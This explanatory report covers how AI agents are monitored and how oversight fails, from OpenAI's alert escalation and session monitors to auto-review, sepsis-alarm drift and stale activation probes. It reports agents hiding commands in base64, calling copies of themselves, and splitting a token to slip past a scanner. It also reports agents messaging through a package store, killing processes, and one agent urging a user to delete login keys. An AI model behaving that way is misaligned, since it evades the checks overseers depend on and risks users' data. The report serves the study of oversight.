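OpenAI's new escalation rule, which it described in August, addresses alerts that come late or are not acted on. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags concerning activity. The most serious alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page security and research staff at any hour, who can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward)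 and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches.

On 27 June staff needed a reason to stop the run, whereas under the new rule they would need to show that the alert was mistaken to keep it going. They could hardly have done so, since they had confirmed that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The rule can still let an hour pass, with 30 minutes for notification and another 30 for a decision, which is enough time for about 160 actions at the average rate of the July attack. This hour begins only after a monitor has detected something.

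The best evidence so far of how this works comes from a real incident in September, when a model in training got round its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to The Tribune, OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. Eighteen minutes is well within the target and much faster than in July. But this is a single case that the company chose to describe, and nobody had yet stopped the model when the review began.

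OpenAI has since shortened the time it takes to stop a model. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central service called Control Room. Every research task needs its permission before the task's model can produce output. Once someone decides to stop a task, the model halts within 35 seconds, and a monitor can also order the stop without waiting for a person. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it works again, so an agent that disabled it would also stop itself.

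The monitors still have to detect the activity first. Diario TI describes a first layer of probes that read the model's internal states and send suspicious activity to a reviewer model and, if necessary, to an investigating agent that can read the agent's full history. For sensitive work, a further layer compares the transcript with network logs, which could expose a faked tool call or an unexpected connection. OpenAI is still testing whether the probes detect forms of misbehaviour they were not built for, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they do not flag. If the probes missed an agent's behaviour entirely, each action would have a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. With twenty such actions, sampled independently, the chance that at least one reached the reviewer would be about 64%.

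## OpenAI's monitor for coding agents: checking nearly every session

OpenAI had no monitor on the research runs where the July intrusion began, but it was already monitoring its internal coding agents. The company described this system in March 2026. By its own count, the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from bespoke or local setups. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful language models. It received the whole session, including everything the agent saw, every tool call, and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts). The more severe cases went to people within 30 minutes.

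OpenAI reported that some agents had encoded commands in base64 to get around monitors. Base64 turns readable text into a string of characters that a simple filter won't recognise. Other agents had called other versions of themselves to bypass restrictions, or had tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI attributed this behaviour to its models being too eager to work around obstacles to a task. It had detected no sabotage, scheming (covertly pursuing a model's own goals) or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

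The severity of a case can depend on how people interpret it. After hundreds of identical requests for the time, one agent began telling the supposed user to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack, but some outside readers thought the agent was trying to make the requests stop.

The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported independently, and others that nobody had reported. This is good evidence that it catches misbehaviour obvious enough for a colleague to notice. It does not measure the miss rate, because it leaves out bad sessions that both the employees and the monitor missed. Suppose 100 sessions were bad and employees reported ten of them. A monitor that flagged those ten and 50 of the others would catch every reported session but miss 40% of the bad ones. If the ten reports were a random sample,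 catching them all would be stronger evidence of a low miss rate, since a monitor that misses 40% of bad sessions would do so less than 1% of the time. But people tend to report what is easy to see, and those cases are probably easier for a monitor to catch too.

A reader raised a similar objection in an online discussion of the system, asking how OpenAI tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. An OpenAI researcher replied that an agent would first have to devise such an attack, and that the monitor should detect the planning in the agent's chain of thought. This defense works only while agents keep writing down their plans. The researcher also said that adversarial testing of the monitor, including attempts to train models to disguise their reasoning, was a high priority.

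### A hundred bad sessions in ten million

High coverage matters most when bad sessions are rare. Suppose that agents run 10 million sessions, of which 100 are bad, and that the operator examines a random 1%. The sample contains one bad session on average. Each bad session has a 99% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that the sample contains none is:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Even a perfect checker would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding nothing. Sampling works better for measuring common behaviour. If 10,000 sessions were bad, the same sample would contain about 100 of them, enough for a reasonable estimate of how often the problem occurs.

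Checking every session removes the risk that a sample will miss the bad ones, but it produces many more false alarms than checking a sample. The table is based on an assumed 10% miss rate and 1% false-alarm rate for the checker.

| | 1% random sample | Every session |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions examined | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Bad sessions among them | 1 on average | 100 |
| True alarms | 0.9 on average | 90 |
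| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 100,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is genuine in either column. With full coverage, reviewing each alarm for five minutes would take about 8,300 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. The operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.008% to make one alarm in ten genuine with the same miss rate. Severity ratings let staff read the worst cases first, but a dangerous session that the monitor rates as minor then has to wait.

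OpenAI faced this trade-off with its automatic code reviewer, which checks every proposed code change within the company. OpenAI accepted somewhat more missed problems in return for fewer false alarms, because users bypass a check that is slow or noisy.

The uncovered 0.1% would be 10,000 of the 10 million sessions. If the bad sessions were spread evenly, the chance of at least one falling in that group would be about 10%. But the uncovered sessions come from custom and local setups, where misbehaviour could be more common.

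### More copies of the same checker

An operator can handle more sessions by running more copies of the checker. If one copy reads 1,000 sessions an hour, 100 copies read 100,000. But all the copies have the same weights and instructions, so an attack that one copy cannot detect gets past the others too.

Having several copies of a checker read the same session helps only with errors that vary between readings. Suppose a checker misses 10% of bad sessions. Three checkers with unrelated errors would all miss the same bad session only 0.1% of the time. But if half of the 10% comes from a blind spot that every copy shares, three copies would still miss about 5%, and so would a thousand. Extra readings can also add false alarms. If an alarm from any one of three checkers is enough to flag a session, and each has a 1% false-alarm rate with unrelated errors, the combined rate is almost 3%, or nearly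 300,000 false alarms in this example.

In the online discussion, readers also debated which model should do the monitoring, given the risk of shared blind spots. OpenAI uses its most powerful models as monitors, so it replaces the monitor as its models improve. This helps keep the monitor up to date, but it may then be the same model as the agent. One reader asked why a model that had begun to scheme would report itself. The OpenAI researcher agreed that collusion was a concern and said the company needed to measure it, but still favoured the strongest models as the main monitors. This was partly because the misbehaviour seen so far was mostly an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. In practice, different monitors, including older models, read each session several times.

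The reader welcomed the mixture and assumed the older models would be cheap. Another participant doubted this because GPT-4 cost more to run than the GPT-5 models, which were among the cheapest per token that OpenAI had made. Small versions of the newer models would be cheaper, but OpenAI trains them to imitate the large ones, so they could inherit their faults.

The newest model is more likely to interpret a new agent's actions correctly. An older model is less likely to share the agent's faults, but it may not recognise new methods. Models from one company probably share some training data and training methods, so even an old monitor's errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Using both makes sense if the operator tracks how often the older monitor catches something the newest one missed. If this almost never happens, the older monitor mainly adds cost and false alarms.

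### A cheap check before an expensive one

Repeated readings by a strong model are expensive. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check a model's output for violations of the company's usage rules, initially added about as much to computing costs as OpenAI's later, wider monitoring. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut this overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and keeping the expensive analysis for the small share it flagged.

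The saving can be large even if the cheap checker is fairly crude. Suppose the strong checker costs 50 times as much per session as the cheap one, and the cheap one flags 2% of acceptable sessions and misses 15% of bad ones. If the cheap checker runs on all 10 million sessions and the strong one runs only on the roughly 200,000 it flags, the total cost is 4% of what it would be to run the strong checker on every session.

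The strong checker reviews only the sessions that the first checker flags, so together they catch about 77 bad sessions, compared with 90 for the strong checker alone. But if the two checkers' errors are unrelated, false alarms fall from about 100,000 to about 2,000, and one alarm in 27 is genuine. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because a harmless session that triggers one checker often triggers the other. Anthropic's two-stage auto mode makes a similar tradeoff.

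Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend monitoring high-stakes uses more heavily than uses such as summarising meeting notes. They point to network security, where companies came to log a sample of traffic, such as one packet in a thousand, and concentrate monitoring where the risk was highest. This saves money safely only if the operator ranks the risks correctly.

### The people who check AI output

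People still have to read the alerts. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, security analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. They also report that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout.

Code review provides a detailed example of AI output growing faster than the number of people who check it. Engineers propose changes to shared code in pull requests, which colleagues normally review before merging them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data include 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's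 load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each person's capacity for close review seems to have stayed about the same, and the additional work went to automated reviewers or was approved quickly. The growth in volume and the fall in coverage imply that the number of pull requests without any human review rose about ninefold.

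The company's basic measures of quality did not worsen: the share of pull requests that it merged stayed nearly flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out hidden problems, since these measures miss many defects. The AI reviewers may have caught defects that people used to catch, or the damage may take longer to appear. The company also had unusually favourable conditions for using AI, with no limit on its tool budget.

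Attention has similarly declined in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code from 224 organizations. Pull requests with traceable AI use were typically less likely than others to receive a formal review from a person other than the author, and the median gap was 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for both groups.

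Reviewers may spend as much effort, or more, on each AI-written change they examine. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, which found that human reviews of AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds. At their own company, He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge.

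In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," because long use of AI systems also weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. They build on an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. People who keep approving routine requests stop reading them closely, and their skills fade as the agent does more of the work. If the developer then trains the agent on those approvals, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes it even harder to check.

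The support for these steps is uneven. Research on people's tendency to accept a machine's wrong suggestions goes back decades. Mitchell and colleagues cite newer evidence that experienced developers assumed a coding agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The fatigue claim also fits Anthropic's permission study, in which testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. The evidence of lasting harm is weaker, because it relies partly on self-reports and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. The training loop is a possible mechanism that nobody has yet measured. The silent approvals at He and colleagues' company are ambiguous, since a reviewer may approve without comment out of fatigue or because the change is clearly safe.

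Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan that is already running. Experience may still help people learn which requests deserve attention, but it doesn't give them more time to read.

Several remedies proposed by Mitchell and colleagues would suit people who read a monitor's alarms. Employers can rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, or have reviewers record their opinion before they see the AI's. They can also plant known errors, called canaries, and give reviewers who miss one a break or retraining. Testers could also plant bad sessions to measure the monitor's own miss rate, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour they thought of. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking reviewers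 is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data to evaluate performance.

### Reviewing actions before they run

OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox and, by default, must ask the user before doing anything outside it. OpenAI saw approval fatigue among users, who could avoid the prompts by switching to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox blocked nothing. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that began with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything, this rule removed most of the protection.

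In April 2026 OpenAI released auto-review, which sends these requests to a separate agent instead of the user. At launch, this agent ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect of the action, and it can refuse actions such as sending secrets to an untrusted destination or deleting data irreversibly. It explains each refusal, so the main agent can look for a safer method.

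In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

Auto-review therefore examined about 7% of the actions, while the March monitor read nearly all sessions. But Auto-review stopped the actions it refused before they took effect, whereas the monitor could only report afterwards.

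Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour. It missed 9.7% of the cases in which an agent was overeager and 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. It missed 9.8% of prompt injections when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, though the team considered most of these misses not serious enough to block. The reviewer also refused 0.9% of real requests that users had approved. This is only a rough false-alarm rate. Users sometimes approve commands they don't understand, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

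Repeated attempts give the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. If each new version of a bad request had an independent 9.7% chance of approval, at least one of ten versions would get through 64% of the time. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a limit that stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, which would lower the chance in this example to about 26%. An agent could avoid three refusals in a row by mixing in harmless requests, but its turn also ends after ten refusals within the last 50 reviews.

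The reviewer sees user messages, tool calls, their results and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning. The March monitor read that reasoning, so it could catch a plan that the agent never mentioned to the user. Auto-review also does not see what an agent does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a defence against scheming, since a model that hides its intentions could make a dangerous request look harmless.

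Each step of a harmful plan can also look acceptable by itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, trained to work alone for very long periods, that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the first attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never received the whole token. The model's reasoning and its comments to the user stated that the purpose was to get past the scanner.

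OpenAI paused access to this model and built a monitor that follows the whole session as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was a command to end every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating may reflect the outcome more than the risk.

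On 20 July 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of these safeguards since restoring limited access several weeks earlier. The same day, its responders linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. By late 2026 OpenAI had extended monitoring to training and evaluation runs that use tools.

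## Hospital sepsis alarms during COVID-19: a fixed model in a changed world

OpenAI's coding agents sometimes tried to get past their monitors, so a miss could come from evasion, unfamiliar circumstances or both. Patients do not try to satisfy or escape the model behind a hospital sepsis alarm, so evasion does not explain the alarm's misses. The alarm judges patients instead of another system's outputs, but it is frozen in the same sense as the checkers described so far and can go out of date in the same way.

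### What a sepsis alarm predicts

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment improves survival, so many hospitals use software to look for patients who are about to develop it. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic health records company Epic Systems. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital.

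The first version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score. The inputs include the patient's age, temperature and other vital signs, laboratory results and medication. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015. Each weight therefore reflects how strongly its input was associated with sepsis in those years.

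The alarm was already weak before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had an AUROC of 0.63 and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, and only about one in eight of those alerts was correct. The effect of COVID-19 therefore has to be measured against this earlier record.

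### More alerts from fewer patients

Wong, Cao and colleagues made part of that comparison in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). They counted the model's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020 and lined up the weeks by the first COVID-19 case. They used the same threshold throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
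|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, although the number of patients fell by 35%.

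Part of the rise in the last column is unrelated to the model's accuracy. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were no longer there. Even if none of these missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to about 14%. The rest of the rise came from about 410 additional alerts a day, which could have been false alarms or correct alerts about patients who were sicker than usual. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their figures how many were false.

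The extra alerts were a burden either way. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals have limited capacity to respond to model alerts.

### Why Michigan switched its alarm off

Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported getting too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the decision to the hospital's committee for clinical AI, which one of them chaired. They call the alerts spurious and explain that the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

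As a made-up example, suppose that before the pandemic, 30 of 100 patients with a certain pattern of fever and blood results had bacterial sepsis. Then 200 patients with COVID-19 arrive with the same pattern, and ten of them also have bacterial sepsis. The model gives all 300 patients the same score, but the share with bacterial sepsis has fallen from 30% to about 13%. The model still calculates the score correctly, but that score now corresponds to a lower chance of bacterial sepsis because COVID-19, which did not exist when Epic chose the weights, produces the same signs.

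The people who ran the alarm judged its alerts "spurious", but they did not report how accurate it was during those weeks. Some of the alerts may have correctly identified sepsis, since COVID-19 can itself lead to it. But hospitals had designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong response. Switching the alarm off also removed its warnings about patients with bacterial sepsis. That loss was probably modest, because the model had missed two thirds of such patients before the pandemic.

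Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found no jump in alerts from other sepsis models during the pandemic. They trained the models on records from two German hospitals and tested them on later patients, up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly between years. The sepsis models' calibration did shift, so a predicted risk of, say, 20% no longer matched the share of patients who developed sepsis, but the team found no loss of clinical usefulness. Unlike Epic's model, these models were trained separately for each hospital, included clinical notes among their inputs and left out some inputs that gave away the diagnosis. Any of these choices by the researchers, most of whom worked for a health software company, might have helped, as might a different mix of patients.

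### A quieter failure over nine years

Michigan's nurses could tell something was wrong because the alarm became noisy, but a frozen model can also get worse too slowly for anyone to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) studied this using records of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. Neural networks trained on patients from 2008–2010 were applied, unchanged, to later groups up to 2017–2019, so the data end before the pandemic. Four hours after admission, the networks predicted death, a long stay, the need for a ventilator and sepsis. Sepsis prediction deteriorated most, with AUROC falling by 0.090.

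To show the effect on a ward, the researchers imagined 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and an alarm that flags anyone with a predicted risk above 10%.

| Model trained on | Applied to | Missed, of 11 with sepsis | False alarms, of 89 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

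The old model misses one more case among the 11 and raises seven more false alarms among the 89, so it flags 38 patients instead of 32. That change took nine years, whereas the share of patients with alerts in the US hospitals more than doubled within weeks. The additional missed case produces no alert, so staff can learn of it only by checking afterwards who developed sepsis.

Retraining on data up to 2016 reduced missed cases from five to three and removed three of the seven extra false alarms. A model trained on 2017–2019 patients produced the fewest false alarms, but at this threshold it missed one more case than the retrained model. It is also an unrealistic standard, because a hospital cannot train on future patients. The study's dates are too coarse to show how quickly the old model declined, so a hospital cannot use them to decide whether to retrain every year or every five years.

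Guo and colleagues also tried methods that need no new diagnoses. These used data from up to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019, without their outcomes, to adjust the model so that it represented old and new patients similarly. On the 100 imagined patients, the version they tested missed three cases and raised 28 false alarms, almost the same as ordinary retraining on data up to 2016.

### A bound on the error in use

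A standard result from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models used on a different population from the one that trained them, helps explain why such methods can fail. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, set out the theory behind it. In words, a rule's error in use is at most its error in development, plus a measure of the difference between the two populations, plus the error of the best single rule for both. In symbols:

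ε_use(h) ≤ ε_dev(h) + ½ d(dev, use) + λ

Here h is the checker's rule, and ε_dev(h) and ε_use(h) are the shares of cases it gets wrong in the development and use populations. The rule comes from a family of rules, such as all logistic regressions on the same inputs. Two rules in the family may disagree more often in one population than in the other, and d is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rates over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of the two error rates that any single rule in the family achieves.

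The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. In use, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is also wrong, so its error is at most the rate of disagreement plus the error of h* in use. The rate of disagreement in use can exceed the rate in development by at most ½ d. In development, the two rules can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates. The error of h in use is therefore at most its error in development plus ½ d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the errors of h* on the two populations.

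The developer can measure the error on the development cases because it already has their labels, meaning a record of which patients had sepsis. A hospital can estimate d from the new patients' charts without labels, because disagreement between two rules depends only on what the rules output. But λ includes the error of h* on the new population, which can't be measured without finding out which of the new patients had sepsis. The derivation in *On $f$-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) writes λ in terms of the true labels of both populations, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it "nonestimable".

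Suppose, as an extreme case, that fever is the only input and that 10% of patients have one both before and after a new disease arrives. Every feverish patient has sepsis before then, and none does afterwards. The rule "flag every fever" makes no errors in development, and d is zero because the share of feverish patients stays the same. After the disease arrives, however, the rule is wrong about 10% of all patients. λ accounts for the whole error, because any rule based on fever alone must be wrong about those 10% in one period or the other. Statistical alarms that monitor only the inputs for shift would not go off.

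In the real pandemic, the mix of patients also changed, so hospitals had some warning from the charts. The methods that Guo and colleagues tested make the old and new populations look more alike, which reduces the middle term. They do not directly reduce λ, and may increase it if they discard information that the model needs. The bound is only an upper limit on error, so a large λ does not prove that a particular model will fail. The bound also gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, although hospitals would not.

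New sepsis labels are slow to collect and depend partly on the definition used. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters. The share with sepsis was 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% depending on the definition, and the same model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. An alarm can also influence its own labels, because some definitions count a case only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may lead them to do so.

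### The revised alarm

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one set of weights, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned the new version to local data. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

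Several things changed at once, so the improvement can't all be credited to fresher data. For example, the 2026 evaluation suggests that using antibiotics as an input may have made the first version less useful. A doctor who has prescribed antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the prescription adds little.

The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the encounters it flagged involved sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so no single national threshold would have caught 60% of cases at both.

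Results also depend on whether researchers evaluate the model per patient or per prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the version without local training at three hospitals near Boston. Judged by each patient's highest score, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it had an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

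The model is still frozen after local training. Dutta and colleagues trained theirs on patients from early 2023 and tested it unchanged from March to August 2024. They detected no drift, but the test was easy because it covered less than six months and no new epidemic. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations still used the original model, compared with 95 on the new one.

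### Approving updates in advance

The FDA now accepts predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers update locked medical software without a new application each time. A manufacturer describes its intended updates when it first applies for authorisation, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates later. The agency proposed the idea in its 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022.

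Under the FDA's final guidance, first issued in December 2024, a manufacturer should describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker of a sepsis alarm might propose to retrain it every year on each hospital's recent patients. The protocol would specify where the new labels come from, which patients will be set aside for testing, and how many misses and false alarms would prevent a release. The model would still be locked between releases.

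Such a plan works best against the gradual decline that Guo and colleagues measured, because a manufacturer can expect medical practice to change without knowing how. The manufacturer would still need new labels, and the plan applies only to software that the FDA regulates as a medical device. It would have been less help in April 2020, when hospitals had only a few weeks of data on COVID-19 patients. For new diseases and other unexpected events, Finlayson and colleagues list retraining and temporary deactivation as possible responses, depending on the cause. Michigan could deactivate its alarm at once. It later resumed using the original model, which triggered alerts there until the new version replaced it in November 2024.

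## Activation probes: fixed monitors inside models that are updated

The sepsis alarms used measurements with a stable meaning. A temperature of 39°C is the same temperature before and after an epidemic, even if it points to a different disease. An activation probe reads the internal numbers of another AI model, which have no meaning outside that model, and the developer can change them all by retraining it. The probe can therefore go out of date overnight, even if users keep sending the same kinds of prompts.

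### How a probe works

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and recalculates the list at every layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, uses 4,096 numbers per token. To build a probe for harmful requests, a developer might run 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts through the model and record the activation at one layer, often at the last token of the prompt. Logistic regression, the method behind the first Epic sepsis model, then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. The finished probe scores a new activation x like this:

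score = σ(w · x + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in the activation, w · x is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and the function σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1.

A probe takes little extra computation because it reads activations the model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's best probes performed about as well as language models that read the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But a probe is tied to one version of one model, whereas a checker that reads text can be used with another model without changes.

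Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. The first separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the second reflects something irrelevant, such as the prompt's length. The probe's weights are 1 and 0, so it uses only the first number and flags a prompt when that number is above 0. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which rotates every activation 30° anticlockwise around the origin.

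| Prompt | Activation before | Total before | Activation after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (1, 2) | 1 | (−0.13, 2.23) | −0.13 |
| Harmful B | (1, −2) | 1 | (1.87, −1.23) | 1.87 |
| Harmless C | (−1, 2) | −1 | (−1.87, 1.23) | −1.87 |
| Harmless D | (−1, −2) | −1 | (0.13, −2.23) | 0.13 |

The frozen probe now misses A and raises a false alarm on D, and its AUROC has fallen from 1 to 0.75. The model still separates harmful from harmless prompts as well as before, and a new probe with weights of 0.87 and 0.5 would classify all four correctly. Whether the rotation causes errors also depends on how much the irrelevant number varies. If it had been 0.5 or −0.5 instead of 2 or −2, the old probe would still have classified all four prompts correctly after the same rotation.

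An update can also shift all the activations without rotating them, which makes the probe's existing threshold unreliable but doesn't change its AUROC. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training a model against a frozen probe shifted the model's activations until the probe flagged no harmful outputs, although a new probe could still have separated harmful outputs from harmless ones.

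### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan tested how often ordinary updates make probes stale, using four monitors on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One monitor detected harmful requests, another detected personal information, and a third separated high-stakes from low-stakes situations in synthetic prompts. The fourth, the "refusal-compliance" monitor, distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them.

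Duan trained the probes on the original models, froze them, and scored them again after up to 12 updates. Five of these were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Six used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. Duan tested three adapters, for following instructions, refusing unsafe requests and removing personal information, each both as a separate add-on and merged into the model. The remaining update, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on a quantized model.

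Each test combined one model, monitor, update, layer and probe. A fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 counted as a "big drop", the study's main measure of staleness. An AUROC below 0.70 counted as an operational failure, meaning the probe was no longer usable.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 1.9% | 0% |
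| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

These 2,520 tests share two models, four datasets and overlapping training examples, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent experiments. But in both models, fine-tuning caused big drops more often than quantization did. With any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, quantization caused big drops in fewer than 7% of tests, and each kind of fine-tuning caused them in more than 35%. Merging the adapters made almost no difference, which suggests that the change in weights causes the drops, however the operator serves the model.

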